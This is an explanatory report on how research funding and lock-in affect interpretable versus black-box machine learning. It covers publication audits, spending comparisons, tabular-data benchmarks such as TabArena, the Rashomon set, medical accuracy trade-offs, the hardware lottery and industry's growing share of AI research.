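The 50% and 25% figures may be inaccurate. The language model recorded how researchers describe their own papers, and "interpretable" is an appealing description. The post-hoc share also looks too low given the list of topics. Moshkovitz and colleagues class sparse autoencoders, mechanistic interpretability and input scores as post-hoc, and these topics seem to cover more than a quarter of the papers, even allowing for overlap. Gemini may have answered "false" for some mechanistic papers because the question was about explaining black boxes, and those papers study the model's internals.

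The audit's figures on model type fit Rudin's original complaint more closely. Only about 16% of the papers studied models other than neural networks. Even if all of those were about interpretable models, at least two-thirds of the papers on interpretable models would still be about neural networks, like the bird classifier from Rudin's group. Rule lists and point tables are therefore a small part of this research. The audit found no papers on models other than neural networks at two more specialised conferences in 2025, one on computer vision and one on language.

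So claim (b) looks doubtful for the big conferences as a whole, where many researchers say they are building interpretable models. It may hold for the small models that lenders and courts could use. The audit did not separate tabular data from other kinds, so it can't show whether post-hoc methods dominate for tabular data, as Van den Bulck and colleagues believe.

The audit more clearly supports the complaint, made by Moshkovitz and colleagues, that the field has invented methods before settling what they are for. Lipton makes a similar complaint about researchers with too many methods in search of problems. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% reported a user study and 11% formally defined their goal. The figure for user studies would be somewhat higher if the audit had included conferences on human-computer interaction, where they are more common. But a funder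 who paid only for interpretable models, as Rudin would like, could still end up with many new methods and little evidence that anyone understands them.

### No count for claim (a)

Nobody appears to have counted how much money or effort goes into black boxes where an interpretable model would be accurate enough. A count would require a list of the predictive models that banks, courts, hospitals and other organisations use, and many of those models are secret. Researchers would then have to try building an interpretable model for each task and compare its accuracy with a black box's, as Rudin and her colleagues did with FICO's loan records. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the task needs a black box, since a better team might have succeeded.

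Publication counts don't measure how widely each kind of model is used. A bank that trains a random forest on its own customers' data doesn't usually publish a paper about it, and a newly published black-box method may never be used in a lending decision.

Surveys of companies give some indirect evidence. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 36% of business leaders in 2025 considered explainability a relevant risk of AI, and 23% said their organisations were actively working to reduce it. Both figures were slightly lower than in 2024. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. But this spending includes lawyers and specialist staff, and the survey gives no separate figures for explaining black-box models or replacing them with transparent ones.

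Claim (a) therefore rests on individual cases, such as COMPAS and the FICO contest, and on comparisons of accuracy.

### Why capital spending is the wrong comparison

The largest sums in AI go to capital spending on buildings, chips and other equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up company forecasts for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. For 2025, Invezz's *Looking ahead to 2026* gives forecasts of $91–93 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $125 billion for Amazon. On these forecasts, Alphabet's spending would more than double in 2026 and Amazon's would rise by about three-quarters.

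Comparing such sums with a research budget, which looks tiny beside them, means little because most of the money goes to data centres that serve customers as well as researchers. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that Google's cloud division sold $20 billion of services in a single quarter. A data centre also lasts for years, while a researcher's salary pays for one year's work. Some of the chips may also run interpretability experiments.

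For claim (c), a better denominator is what a company spends on developing its models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in its *Company spending breakdown* that Anthropic's expenses were about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models and about $2.7 billion for running them for customers. The estimate relies on press reports and partly on the company's own projections near the end of the year.

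How small interpretability funding looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. The $50 million that one interpretability startup raised in 2025 equals about 0.007% of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, and about 1.2% of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025. Neither percentage is a true share, because the startup's money is not part of either total, but the second compares one research cost with another.

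Calculating interpretability's true share at Anthropic would also require a figure for interpretability alone, but Epoch AI's categories don't separate it from other research. A company could provide that figure by reporting how many of its researchers work on understanding models and how much computing they use.

Data-centre spending has even less to do with claims (a) and (b), since a court can apply a three-rule model without a computer. The right denominator for claim (a) would be what organisations spend on buying and building predictive models, and for claim (b), the total budget for transparency research.

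### A low share can still be too high

Whether an area needs more money depends on what additional funding would achieve there compared with elsewhere, which even perfect spending and publication figures would not show.

Suppose a funder spends $90 million a year on making black-box lending models more accurate and $10 million on interpretable ones. It judges both programmes by how many wrong loan decisions they prevent each year. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, so each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. A simple formula with this property is:

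wrong decisions prevented = k × √x

Here x is spending in millions of dollars, and k is higher in more productive areas. Let k be 1,000 for black-box models. The funder doesn't know k for interpretable models, but it might be 200 or 500.

| Programme | Spending | Wrong decisions prevented | Extra decisions prevented by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (k = 1,000) | $90 million | 9,487 | 53 |
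| Interpretable models, if k = 200 | $10 million | 632 | 31 |
| Interpretable models, if k = 500 | $10 million | 1,581 | 77 |

If k is 200, the next million does more good when spent on black boxes, so interpretable models get too much money even with only a tenth of the total. If k is 500, they get too little. The money is best divided so that the last dollar does equal good in both programmes, which under this formula means in proportion to k². Interpretable models should get about $4 million of the $100 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. Their share of spending is 10% in both cases, so the funder could learn which case it was in only from evidence about results, such as how accurate interpretable models are.

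The formula also assumes that returns fall from the first dollar. If a neglected area first needs shared software and trained people, as Rudin's argument suggests, the next $1 million might achieve almost nothing even though the next $20 million would achieve a lot.

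## How much accuracy do transparent models give up?

A funder choosing between black boxes and interpretable models needs to know how much less accurate the interpretable ones are. If the difference is large, current funding may already be well allocated. The difference depends on the type of data, and the best evidence comes from tabular data.

### Fixed datasets and whole projects

In the New York electrical grid project, the team gained more accuracy by reworking its data than it could have by changing algorithms. Rudin concludes that a transparent model can end up more accurate than a black-box one.

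That argument is about whole projects, in which people look at the results, change the data and try again. Most published comparisons instead test every algorithm on the same finished table. Rudin and her colleagues think interpretable models do well in that setting too. They write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, and that logistic regression, a simple linear model for yes/no outcomes, is often hard to beat. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that supports them. More than 15 years earlier, the statistician David Hand had found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known public collection of datasets.

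Both kinds of model have improved since then. Rudin warns against comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, so a fair test should use recent methods of both kinds.

### The best current comparison

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and very small datasets, among others. The 51 include FICO's home-equity loan records, credit-card defaults and company bankruptcies. The team tried 200 random settings for most models and runs a public leaderboard that other researchers can add to.

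The highest-ranked interpretable model is the explainable boosting machine. It is a kind of generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a curve that a person can look at, such as one showing how risk changes with the age of a borrower's accounts. Explainable boosting machines can also include contributions from pairs of features.

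XGBoost, one of its black-box rivals, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Newer rivals include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, such a network uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the rest, without further training.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduced the leaderboard at the end of October 2026, when it had 99 entries. These are five of them:

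| Model | Interpretable? | Elo rating | Average shortfall | Pairs in the right order (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% | 84 |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18.1% | 81 |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% | 80 |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,138 | 23.4% | 79 |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 34.6% | 76 |

In the Elo rating, which comes from chess, a model that leads another by d points should beat it on a share of datasets equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The shortfall is how much lower the best model's error was than a given model's on each dataset, averaged over all 51.

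The last column roughly converts the shortfalls into loan decisions. It is based on how often a model rates the defaulter as riskier in 100 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid. The conversion assumes that the explainable boosting machine gets 80 pairs right and that every model has its average shortfall.

XGBoost leads the explainable boosting machine by 116 rating points, so it should win on about 66% of datasets. The margins of error on the two ratings don't overlap, so the lead is probably real, but it amounts to about one extra pair in 100. The explainable boosting machine should beat a tuned random forest on about 62% of datasets. A bank that uses a random forest, like the one in the German loan example, could probably switch to an interpretable model without losing accuracy.

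The linear model does much worse, and XGBoost should beat it on about 90% of datasets. This counts against the claim that logistic regression is hard to beat, at least when nobody reworks the data first.

Foundation models are a bigger problem for Rudin's argument. On these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 99% of datasets, and in the illustration it gets about four more pairs right. Figures in *Seldon TFM family* (2026) put a newer model, LimiX-2-1016, at a rating of 1,998.

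The gap has grown quickly. In the 2025 results, on the same 51 datasets, the explainable boosting machine's shortfall was 15.0% and XGBoost's was 9.4%. Both figures have risen since, mainly because the best models improved. Rudin's claim that complex models have no significant advantage on tabular data was roughly right for good interpretable models when the strongest rivals were boosted trees, but it is harder to defend in late 2026.

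Results on individual datasets also differ a lot from the average. In 2025, a version of the explainable boosting machine was the most accurate method on two of the 51 datasets, while XGBoost was the most accurate on one. A lender therefore has to test models on its own records. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model, and measuring the gain from each step up in complexity.

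### What the leaderboard leaves out

Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, the creation of more informative columns from existing ones, and they acknowledge that it could change the ranking. The grid team gained most from this kind of work. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence about fixed tables but weak evidence about whole projects. Rudin's case about whole projects rests largely on experience.

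TabArena also includes only datasets that researchers can fairly split at random into training and test rows. A lender trains on past customers and predicts what future ones will do, perhaps in a different economy. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that Cheng and colleagues also used, has 142 datasets, some split by date or by group. None of the 41 entries on its classification leaderboard is an explainable boosting machine. On the 98 classification datasets, tuned XGBoost should beat a tuned linear model about 73% of the time. The figure for TabArena is 90%, but it also covers predictions of numerical outcomes.

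The growing gap might reflect a real limit on interpretable models, or it might reflect where developers have put their effort. Most of the leaderboard's entries are black boxes, and teams keep refining them. Cheng and colleagues at the company Bairong improved the artificial training tables and part of the design of an existing foundation model, and gained 115 Elo points over the original. Training took roughly 2,700 to 3,500 hours of computing on specialised chips.

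Some researchers are trying to apply the same approach to interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that estimates all the curves of an additive model in one step. If more work of this kind closed the accuracy gap, that would be good evidence that neglect had caused it.

### The price of a very small model

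An explainable boosting machine for FICO's 23 features can have 23 curves, plus terms for some pairs of features, which is far more to take in than three rules on a card. Rudin and her colleagues deny that interpretability in general reduces accuracy, but they concede that sparsity almost always does, especially in extremely small models.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only interpretable methods, using 216 real-world datasets. On the 137 with a numerical outcome, such as a price, the explainable boosting machine came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 with a yes/no outcome, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and one old method did badly. The other methods were hard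 to tell apart. They included logistic regression and optimal sparse trees, which are small decision trees that an algorithm has proved to be the best of their kind.

Lending and parole are mostly yes/no problems, so a court or bank may lose little by choosing a small tree over a set of curves. Billa and colleagues got the same result when they scored the predicted probabilities instead of the yes/no answers. But they tested no black boxes, so their study can't show how far these methods fall short of the best models.

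They do cite one study as strong evidence against the trade-off, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), which compares additive models. Its first version came out in September 2024, before the foundation models that now lead TabArena.

### Why a simple model can be accurate

Rudin's theoretical explanation for accurate simple models is the Rashomon set, which has a formal definition. Let F be all the models of some type, L(f) the error of model f on the data, and f\* the model with the lowest error. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is:

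{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers that show whether each has missed a payment and whether their card balance is high. This makes four groups, with 250 people in each in this example. A rule predicts either default or repayment for each group, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The table gives the number of defaults in two imaginary sets of records.

| Group of 250 borrowers | Defaults, noisy records | Defaults, patterned records |
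|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| High balance only | 120 | 210 |
| Missed payment only | 120 | 210 |
| Both | 190 | 40 |

In the noisy records, the best rule predicts default only for people with both problems. It makes 340 mistakes, an error rate of 34%. The two groups with only one problem are nearly evenly split between people who default and people who don't, so changing the prediction for either group adds only 10 mistakes. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the Rashomon set contains four of the 16 rules: predict default for people with both problems, anyone with a missed payment, anyone with a high balance, or anyone with either problem. The two rules that use a single fact are each one percentage point less accurate than the best rule.

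Loan and arrest records are often noisy because the outcomes depend on events missing from the data, such as losing a job. The fine distinctions in a complicated model then add very little accuracy, and many different models perform almost equally well. The more of these models there are, and the more they vary, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

Rudin describes algorithms that look for a simple model by minimising the error plus λ times the size of the model. If size means the number of facts used and λ is 0.02, the two-fact rule scores 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.38 and a one-fact rule scores 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so the algorithm picks a one-fact rule for its lower score. Choosing λ means judging how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model.

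The patterned records show that the argument can fail. In these records, people tend to default if they have exactly one of the two problems. The rule that captures this pattern has an error of 16%, and every other rule has an error of at least 33%. The Rashomon set contains only the best rule, which uses both facts. A rule that uses only missed payments is wrong half the time.

A large Rashomon set is not enough either if every model in it is complicated. The set also depends on which model counts as best. Rudin suggests measuring the tolerance from the accuracy of boosted decision trees. If a foundation model reached an error of 31% by using other columns in the noisy records, the limit would fall from 36% to 33% with the same two-point tolerance, and all four rules would exceed it. Recent progress on TabArena may be having this effect on real datasets, although a lender could reasonably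 accept a larger tolerance.

### Images

A single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, so images are more like the patterned records. A sparse model that used five pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin and her colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, and they try to make those networks more interpretable.

Their bird classifier, described earlier, is an ordinary image network with an extra layer at the end that compares the image with training photographs. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

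Rudin claims that such networks roughly match the originals' accuracy but gives no figures. *Interpretable Machine Learning* goes further, citing several designs that are said to lose no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. Both claims come from people who build these networks.

The bird classifier may lose little accuracy partly because it keeps most of the original network. The earlier layers still turn pixels into features that the last layer can compare, and people can't follow those layers any better than before. A user learns that the network matched the bird's throat to a sparrow's throat, but not why it scored the two as similar. *Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes fully from partially interpretable models, and by that standard the bird classifier is only partially interpretable. An additive model of loan risk gives up some accuracy but leaves nothing hidden,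 so a funder should not treat the two results as equivalent.

### Language

No interpretable model matches frontier models at language. The projects mentioned earlier that build explanations into a language model during training are attempts to narrow this gap. Researchers can measure how much performance this approach gives up by training a constrained network and an ordinary one on the same text with the same amount of computing, then comparing how well they predict the next word and perform useful tasks. A performance gap that is small between small models might be larger at the size of a frontier model.

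The Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect that a simple model could match a frontier model. A model that answers questions about history, law and chemistry has to store a huge number of facts, so every accurate one is probably large. An interpretable version would have to consist of parts that people could inspect one at a time, because nobody could take in the whole. For now, anyone who needs a frontier model's capabilities has to accept a black box. This doesn't justify using a black box to score loan applications, which is a much narrower task.

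### Should doctors ever prefer the less accurate model?

In medicine, a small loss of accuracy could lead to deaths. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues against putting accuracy first, but also describes the case for doing so.

Alex John London, an ethicist, argues that any less accurate model puts patients at risk. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for this risk. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. The public may partly agree with London, since members of a citizens' jury were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

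The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though. Doctors can rely on a drug they don't understand if trials show that patients who take it get better, but a model's high score on old medical records doesn't show that using it helps patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes fertility clinics that used black boxes in IVF treatment without randomised trials. In one case, the reported accuracy was too high because the test included many obvious cases. This objection would not apply to a black box that had been through a proper trial.

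Hatherley and colleagues argue that accurate predictions help patients only if doctors use them well, and that doctors may ignore a model they don't understand. In interviews they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said the software "doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would look at the area anyway. For that purpose, knowing why the software picked an area may matter more than a slightly better hit rate.

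A less accurate interpretable model can still get more patients treated if doctors act on its warnings more often. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that their doctors have missed, and a black box flags 90 of them while an interpretable model flags 85. If doctors act on 70% of the black box's warnings and 80% of the interpretable model's, 63 patients get treatment with the black box and 68 with the interpretable model. If doctors act on 80% of the warnings from both, the black box does better, by 72 to 68. Accuracy benchmarks don't measure how doctors respond. An interpretable model could also do harm if doctors accepted a false alarm because they found its reasons convincing.

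Hatherley and colleagues doubt that adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box is a workable compromise. Software might highlight the part of a breast scan that most influenced its diagnosis, but this gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change their mind. For some tasks, no explanation is necessary. Rudin and colleagues give the example of software that outlines the chambers of the heart, because a doctor can see whether the outline is right and correct it.

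The two sides disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London rejects a blanket preference for simpler models when there is no evidence of a benefit, while Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the less accurate model is sometimes better for patients. They differ mainly over who has to supply the evidence. London expects it from those who prefer the simpler model, and Hatherley and colleagues reply that nobody should assume a more accurate model improves patients' health. Researchers could test both assumptions for a particular disease by randomly assigning hospitals to one model or the other and comparing patients' outcomes.

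## How does funding decide which methods become practical?

Accuracy comparisons show how good methods are now, after decades in which some received far more investment than others. Funding pays for chips that run a method quickly, training for people to use it, and data, software and free models that newcomers can build on. This makes the method cheaper to use, which gives the next funder a reason to choose it.

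### Chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker, then at Google, used neural networks as the main example. Training one consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor (CPU) can carry out any complex series of instructions, but it works through them one at a time and fetches data through a narrow channel to memory. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers built GPUs for video games and animation, and researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s.

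In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Chipmakers now design chips specifically for neural networks. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, according to figures Hooker cites. It pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so manufacturers prefer to serve models that companies already use. Capsule networks, designed in 2017 to fix weaknesses in ordinary image networks such as their trouble with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Specialised chips can therefore make an unusual idea hard to try, though capsule networks may or may not have been a good idea.

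*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, because chips optimised for transformers, the dominant design, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. But researchers have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market for the chips.

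Chips are probably a minor obstacle for small transparent models. Any computer can apply a three-rule list, and the difficult part, searching for the best rules, probably gains less from GPUs than neural networks do. Rudin's bird classifier can use the same chips as the black-box network it is built from. The hardware lottery could matter more for neural networks with most of their connections removed, which would presumably be easier for people to trace. Hooker reports that the chips of the time could not run such networks efficiently unless the connections were removed in a regular pattern, although the first chips designed to help were already on sale in 2020.

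### What students learn

Rudin knew nothing about interpretability when she began the New York grid project, because "they didn't teach it to anyone", she says in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*. Her training had assumed that the algorithm would handle the data by itself. She found that researchers mostly worked on low-stakes problems with clean, public datasets, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022).

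The grid project needed a different skill: discussing models with the electricity company. People who have only downloaded finished datasets get little practice at this. One of the team's models relied on the number of neutral cables at each manhole, and the company objected that this should not matter. The team investigated and found a flaw in the database.

Rudin describes only her own education, but AI has an earlier example of training that favoured one approach. Until the mid-1990s, teachers expected AI students to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages well suited to logical rules. Hooker describes neural networks as cumbersome to write in either, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++. At that time, the training favoured hand-written rules, which people could read.

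Skills gained on one project also speed up later ones. Rudin's group spent a long time building an interpretable network for reading mammograms. Two of her students and a doctor then adapted it to brain-wave recordings of critically ill patients and trained the new version within a couple of months. Investment in transparent methods can therefore compound too, if there is enough of it.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argues that the current methods for building frontier models have a "first mover advantage". Companies pay well for the skills these methods require, so more people learn them, and those people are best placed to improve the same methods. Google DeepMind expects current methods to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment.

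### Data, computing power and people

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's role in a 2023 article in *Science*. They argue that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* calls the three key ingredients of modern AI research. These are some of their figures:

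| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences (at least one industry co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models counted in Stanford HAI's AI Index, and universities produced one. But people who stayed in academia accounted for all of the 22% rise in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada from 2022 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). About 63% of new PhDs went to industry in 2024. An earlier edition gave 70.7% for 2022, but Stanford HAI now describes industry's share as flat, so the two figures may not be comparable.

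Academic researchers also still write most AI papers. Among 2024 publications whose authors' employers are known, 68% came from academia and 11.5% from industry. Preprints written only by company researchers roughly doubled from 2023 to 2024, but *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found the strongest growth over 2021–2025 in academic preprints.

Companies do not pay directly for most academic work. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the funding acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers credited a company, 51% credited only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The company figures are a minimum, since researchers employed by a company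 have no reason to acknowledge it as a funder. Company-funded papers were also more likely to be highly cited, at 12%, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

Companies can steer research without funding it by making some kinds of work cheaper. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include language models. The senior author was an academic on 4,851 of the papers and worked in industry on 1,425. The median accepted paper used only four GPUs, far too few to train a frontier model. Most of this research starts from a model someone else trained, and Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, were the most popular.

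Only about 15% of the papers gave details of their funding, but roughly 85% of those credited a government. Governments were therefore funding research on methods that companies had paid to make practical. The share of accepted papers about foundation models at eight conferences rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

It is less certain that all this has narrowed the field. Joel Klinger and colleagues found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that topics became more varied as deep learning emerged, but that this variety later stagnated or perhaps began to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, focusing on language, images and the infrastructure for scaling up deep learning. Smaller universities may have helped preserve variety. The study predates the boom in language models, which has probably concentrated research further.

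### What influential papers claim to value

Funding could also affect what researchers count as a good result. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each of the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They noted every quality that the writers presented as desirable, covering more than 3,500 sentences, and compiled a list of 59 values.

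| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Only 15% of the papers justified how their work met a need in society, and 68% didn't mention such a need. Two papers mentioned possible harms. "Efficiency" usually meant being able to train a larger model, and few of the papers that praised efficiency valued using fewer resources.

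This fits Rudin's complaint about reviewers, because designers of a rule list that only matches the best black box have no performance gain to report, though they could still claim novelty or speed. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose the most-cited papers, so the percentages describe influential rather than typical research. Judging which values a paper expresses also takes interpretation, and two team members reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

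The share of these papers with ties to companies, through staff or funding, rose from 45% in 2008–2009 to 79% in 2018–2019. This doesn't show that companies made researchers care about performance, because the percentages for values combine both periods. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), a later study of research values, left any link with funding for future work. The evidence that funding affects researchers' values is weaker than the evidence for the other steps by which funding makes methods practical.

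### How a small lead becomes a large gap

Economists call it path dependence when past decisions constrain present choices. Lock-in makes a choice hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of Britain's rival railways, which laid tracks of different widths until an 1846 law set a standard. The economist Brian Arthur argued that positive feedback can keep a technology dominant even if its rivals are not fundamentally worse. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) connects his argument with Hooker's, because better chips, larger models, growing demand and more software have all reinforced one another.

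An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a bank can choose between a black-box method and a transparent one that are equally promising. Building a model with either costs $100,000 at first. Every $1 million that anyone invests in a method, whether in software, training or research, cuts its cost by 2%. After a total investment of I million dollars:

cost of one model = $100,000 × 0.98^I

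The black-box method starts with one extra $1 million grant. Companies then invest $10 million a year, with $8 million going to whichever method is cheaper and $2 million to the other.

| Years | Cost of a black-box model | Cost of a transparent model | Black box's lead in total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $98,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 | $83,400 | $96,000 | $7 million |
| 5 | $43,700 | $81,700 | $31 million |
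| 10 | $19,500 | $66,800 | $61 million |

One early grant has turned a $2,000 cost difference into one of $47,300. A bank manager in year 10 would be right that transparent models cost more than three times as much, but might wrongly conclude that they always will.

To reverse the lead, a public funder must raise total investment in the transparent method above total investment in the black box. This costs just over $1 million at the start, but more than $61 million after ten years. Once the transparent method is cheaper, companies move their $8 million to it and the subsidy can stop.

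The speed of the subsidy matters as much as its size. Companies put $6 million a year more into the black box than into its rival, so an annual subsidy of $5 million would never close the gap. A subsidy of $7 million a year, starting in year 5, would take more than 31 years and cost more than $217 million. A lump sum of just over $31 million in year 5 would close the gap immediately. Real research fields can't absorb money that quickly, because it takes years to train people, but the example suggests that small permanent programmes may achieve little.

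Sometimes no subsidy of this kind would work. Suppose a transparent model can never cost less than $30,000, because an expert has to spend weeks choosing its constraints. By year 8 a black-box model costs $26,900, so no further investment can make the transparent model cheaper. Even if companies had switched to transparent models earlier, they would switch back once slow improvements, funded at $2 million a year, brought the cost of a black-box model below $30,000. To keep companies using transparent models, the funder would have to pay part of the cost of each model indefinitely.

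The example assumes that companies choose where to invest based on today's costs. If they looked only at long-term promise, they would invest equally in both methods and the lead would stay at $1 million. According to Google DeepMind, they don't because investment in current methods promises benefits much sooner. Lock-in also lasts only while the leading method keeps getting cheaper. If both methods eventually reached the same minimum cost, the other would catch up.

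Concentrating investment isn't necessarily wasteful, either. If companies had ignored the early grant and put $5 million a year into each method, both would cost about $36,000 after ten years, nearly twice the price of the black box in the table. Lock-in does harm when the neglected method has another advantage. In this example, a bank would choose the transparent model only if being able to read it were worth more than $47,300 to the bank. With equal investment, the transparent model would have cost no more than the black box.

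AI may strengthen lock-in. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that using AI to speed up research within existing approaches makes those approaches more productive, and so harder to abandon.

### Did the money follow success?

A simpler rival explanation is that investors backed deep learning because it worked. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli examine the usual explanation for its rise, a neural network's success in the 2012 ImageNet contest for classifying images. The timing fits, since the sharp growth in company funding in Gnewuch and Ruas's data came after 2015. Rudin herself said in 2022 that neural networks were the only technique that worked on raw data such as images.

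However, it is hard to tell whether deep learning succeeded because its methods are better or because they received more money. Thompson, quoted by MIT Sloan, said that "an incredible allocation of resources" lay behind deep learning's success. Google DeepMind knows of no alternative that comes close to current methods for frontier AI, but this would be true even if funding explained the difference, because neglected methods have had little chance to mature.

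Tabular data offer a better test of whether investment is driven by accuracy or by lock-in. For years, good interpretable models were almost as accurate as black boxes on these data, so if money follows accuracy, black boxes should have attracted little investment during that time. If lock-in drives investment, researchers and companies would have chosen black boxes anyway, because they already had the skills and software. COMPAS and the FICO contest look more like lock-in, but nobody has measured the investment. The recent lead of tabular foundation models fits either explanation, because their developers may have spotted a more promising method or their spending may have created the lead.

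A funder could test whether past neglect explains the accuracy gap between interpretable methods and black boxes by giving two teams the same budget, computing power and time. One team would try to improve an interpretable method and the other a black box, and the funder would compare how much accuracy each gained. If the interpretable method caught up, neglect would be the likely reason for the gap. If it improved no faster than before, funders were probably right to favor black boxes. The trial would have to be long enough for the interpretable team to build the tools that the black-box team already had.

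Neural networks were once the neglected method. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of training them, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that later did well on images. Yet the field did not widely accept deep networks as promising until about two decades later. Hooker blames the delay mainly on hardware. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that these networks needed machines that could do many calculations at once, but the special-purpose chips they built were too expensive to keep improving without a mass market.

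This history supports the lock-in explanation in one respect. Poor results in 1995 were weak evidence about what neural networks could do, because nobody could afford to train large ones. Anyone who judged them only by those results would have underestimated them. The same could be true of interpretable methods now, which is one argument for public funding of unfashionable research, such as the work of the British laboratories funded to seek alternatives to today's architectures.

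In other respects, the history is evidence against lock-in. Hand-written rules had the students, the programming languages and the support of hardware projects such as Japan's "fifth generation" computers and the American Connection Machine, whose maker went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out. Neural networks still overtook the rules, with the help of chips that video-game players had paid for. The networks kept improving as companies spent more on them, which suggests that investors were responding to real promise as well as habit.

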